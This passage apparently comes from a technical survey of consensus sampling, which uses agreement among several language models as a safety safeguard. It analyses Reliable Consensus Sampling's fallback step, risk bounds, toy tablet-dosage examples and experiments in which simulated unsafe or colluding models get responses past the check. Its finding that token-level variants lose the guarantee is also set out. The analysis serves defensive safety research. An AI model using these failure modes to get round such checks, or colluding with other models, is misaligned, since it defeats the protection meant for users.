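A harmless difference in style can prevent agreement. Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin its responses with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, although it had 64 attempts at each. The same could happen with two safe models that open their refusals with different standard phrases.

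### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all $R$ attempts fail, it keeps the rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to $s$ of them. It scores each one by adding up the $k - s$ largest probabilities that the models gave that response, then returns the response with the highest score.

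This adds a term to the risk bound:

$$\Pr(y \in F) \le R \times \text{mean risk of the } s \text{ safest models} + (1-Z)^R \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the fallback step returns a forbidden response. The paper calls the extra term negligible, but that is true only if $R$ is much larger than $1/Z$. In the 500-token example with 20 attempts, $(1-Z)^R$ is at least 0.93, so the extra term is at least $0.93\rho$.

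If the tablet example has a third policy that always writes "2 tablets, 4 times", consensus sampling with $s = 2$ always abstains, because each response has probability 0 under two of the three policies. In Reliable Consensus Sampling, all three responses tie at the fallback step. If it breaks ties at random, it prescribes 8 tablets a third of the time.

The paper's experiments used three Qwen models' probabilities on harmful requests to represent safe models, and altered those probabilities to simulate unsafe ones. They recorded which kind of model produced the returned response but did not judge its content. The table gives the percentage of requests with each outcome, and the figures for unsafe models are what is left after subtracting the other outcomes from 100%.

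| Unsafe models | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 |
| A minority | Reliable version | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 |
| Half | Reliable version | 81.5 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 |
| Colluding | Reliable version | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 |

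The paper reports a large gain in safety because its "safe rate" counts abstentions as failures. But when a minority of the models were unsafe, the new method returned an unsafe model's response on more than twice as many requests as the old one. The unsafe models' share of returned responses fell from 28 to 17 per cent. The new method therefore looks better if users always need an answer, but worse if abstaining does little harm. Neither figure measures risk directly, because an unsafe model can write a harmless response.

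Another variant learns from later feedback. If someone finds that a returned response was unsafe, the system handles similar requests without the model that gave that response the highest probability. In the simulations, this model was unsafe about 90 per cent of the time.

### Why the proof does not carry over to single tokens

Applying the acceptance rule to each token would avoid discarding whole responses, but it would lose the guarantee. Suppose the system gets one attempt per token and abstains if it rejects any token. At each prefix, the mean of the $s$ smallest next-token probabilities is at most the mean of the safe models' probabilities. Multiplying the safe models' means along a response gives its probability under their linear blend. The system's risk is therefore at most the blend's risk, but the blend can be unsafe even if each model is safe alone.

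The three tablet policies reach this bound. They give "2 tablets" probabilities 1, 0 and 1, so the mean of the two smallest is 1/2. After "2 tablets", they give "4 times" probabilities 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is again 1/2. The system therefore prescribes 8 tablets a quarter of the time, as often as the linear blend of the two safe policies does.

Retrying rejected tokens makes this worse. Only one token can be accepted at each of the two steps, so with unlimited retries the system always prescribes 8 tablets. Retrying divides by the acceptance probability at every prefix, much as logit averaging divides by the overlap.

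With $s = 1$ and no retries, the guarantee does hold, because the product of the smallest token probabilities is at most any one model's probability for the whole response. With retries, it fails here too. In the web-text test by Vyas and colleagues, taking the smaller of the two larger models' probabilities for each token and then normalising allowed an average increase of 0.228 bits per token. If every token had that increase, the bound for a 100-token response would allow about 7 million times the risk of either model.

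Token-level rules can still work well in practice. Narang and colleagues compared several on six models, five trained on harmful medical advice and one on good advice. Taking the smallest probability for each token and normalising gave harmful answers to 22 of 320 requests. Whole-response consensus with $s = 1$ returned only 89 answers, 2 of them harmful. Another token-level rule starts from the original model's probabilities and changes them only where all six fine-tuned models moved in the same direction. It answered every request and gave 5 harmful answers, compared with 3 from the original model. This rule depends on the original model being safe, because it keeps that model's probabilities wherever the fine-tuned models disagree.
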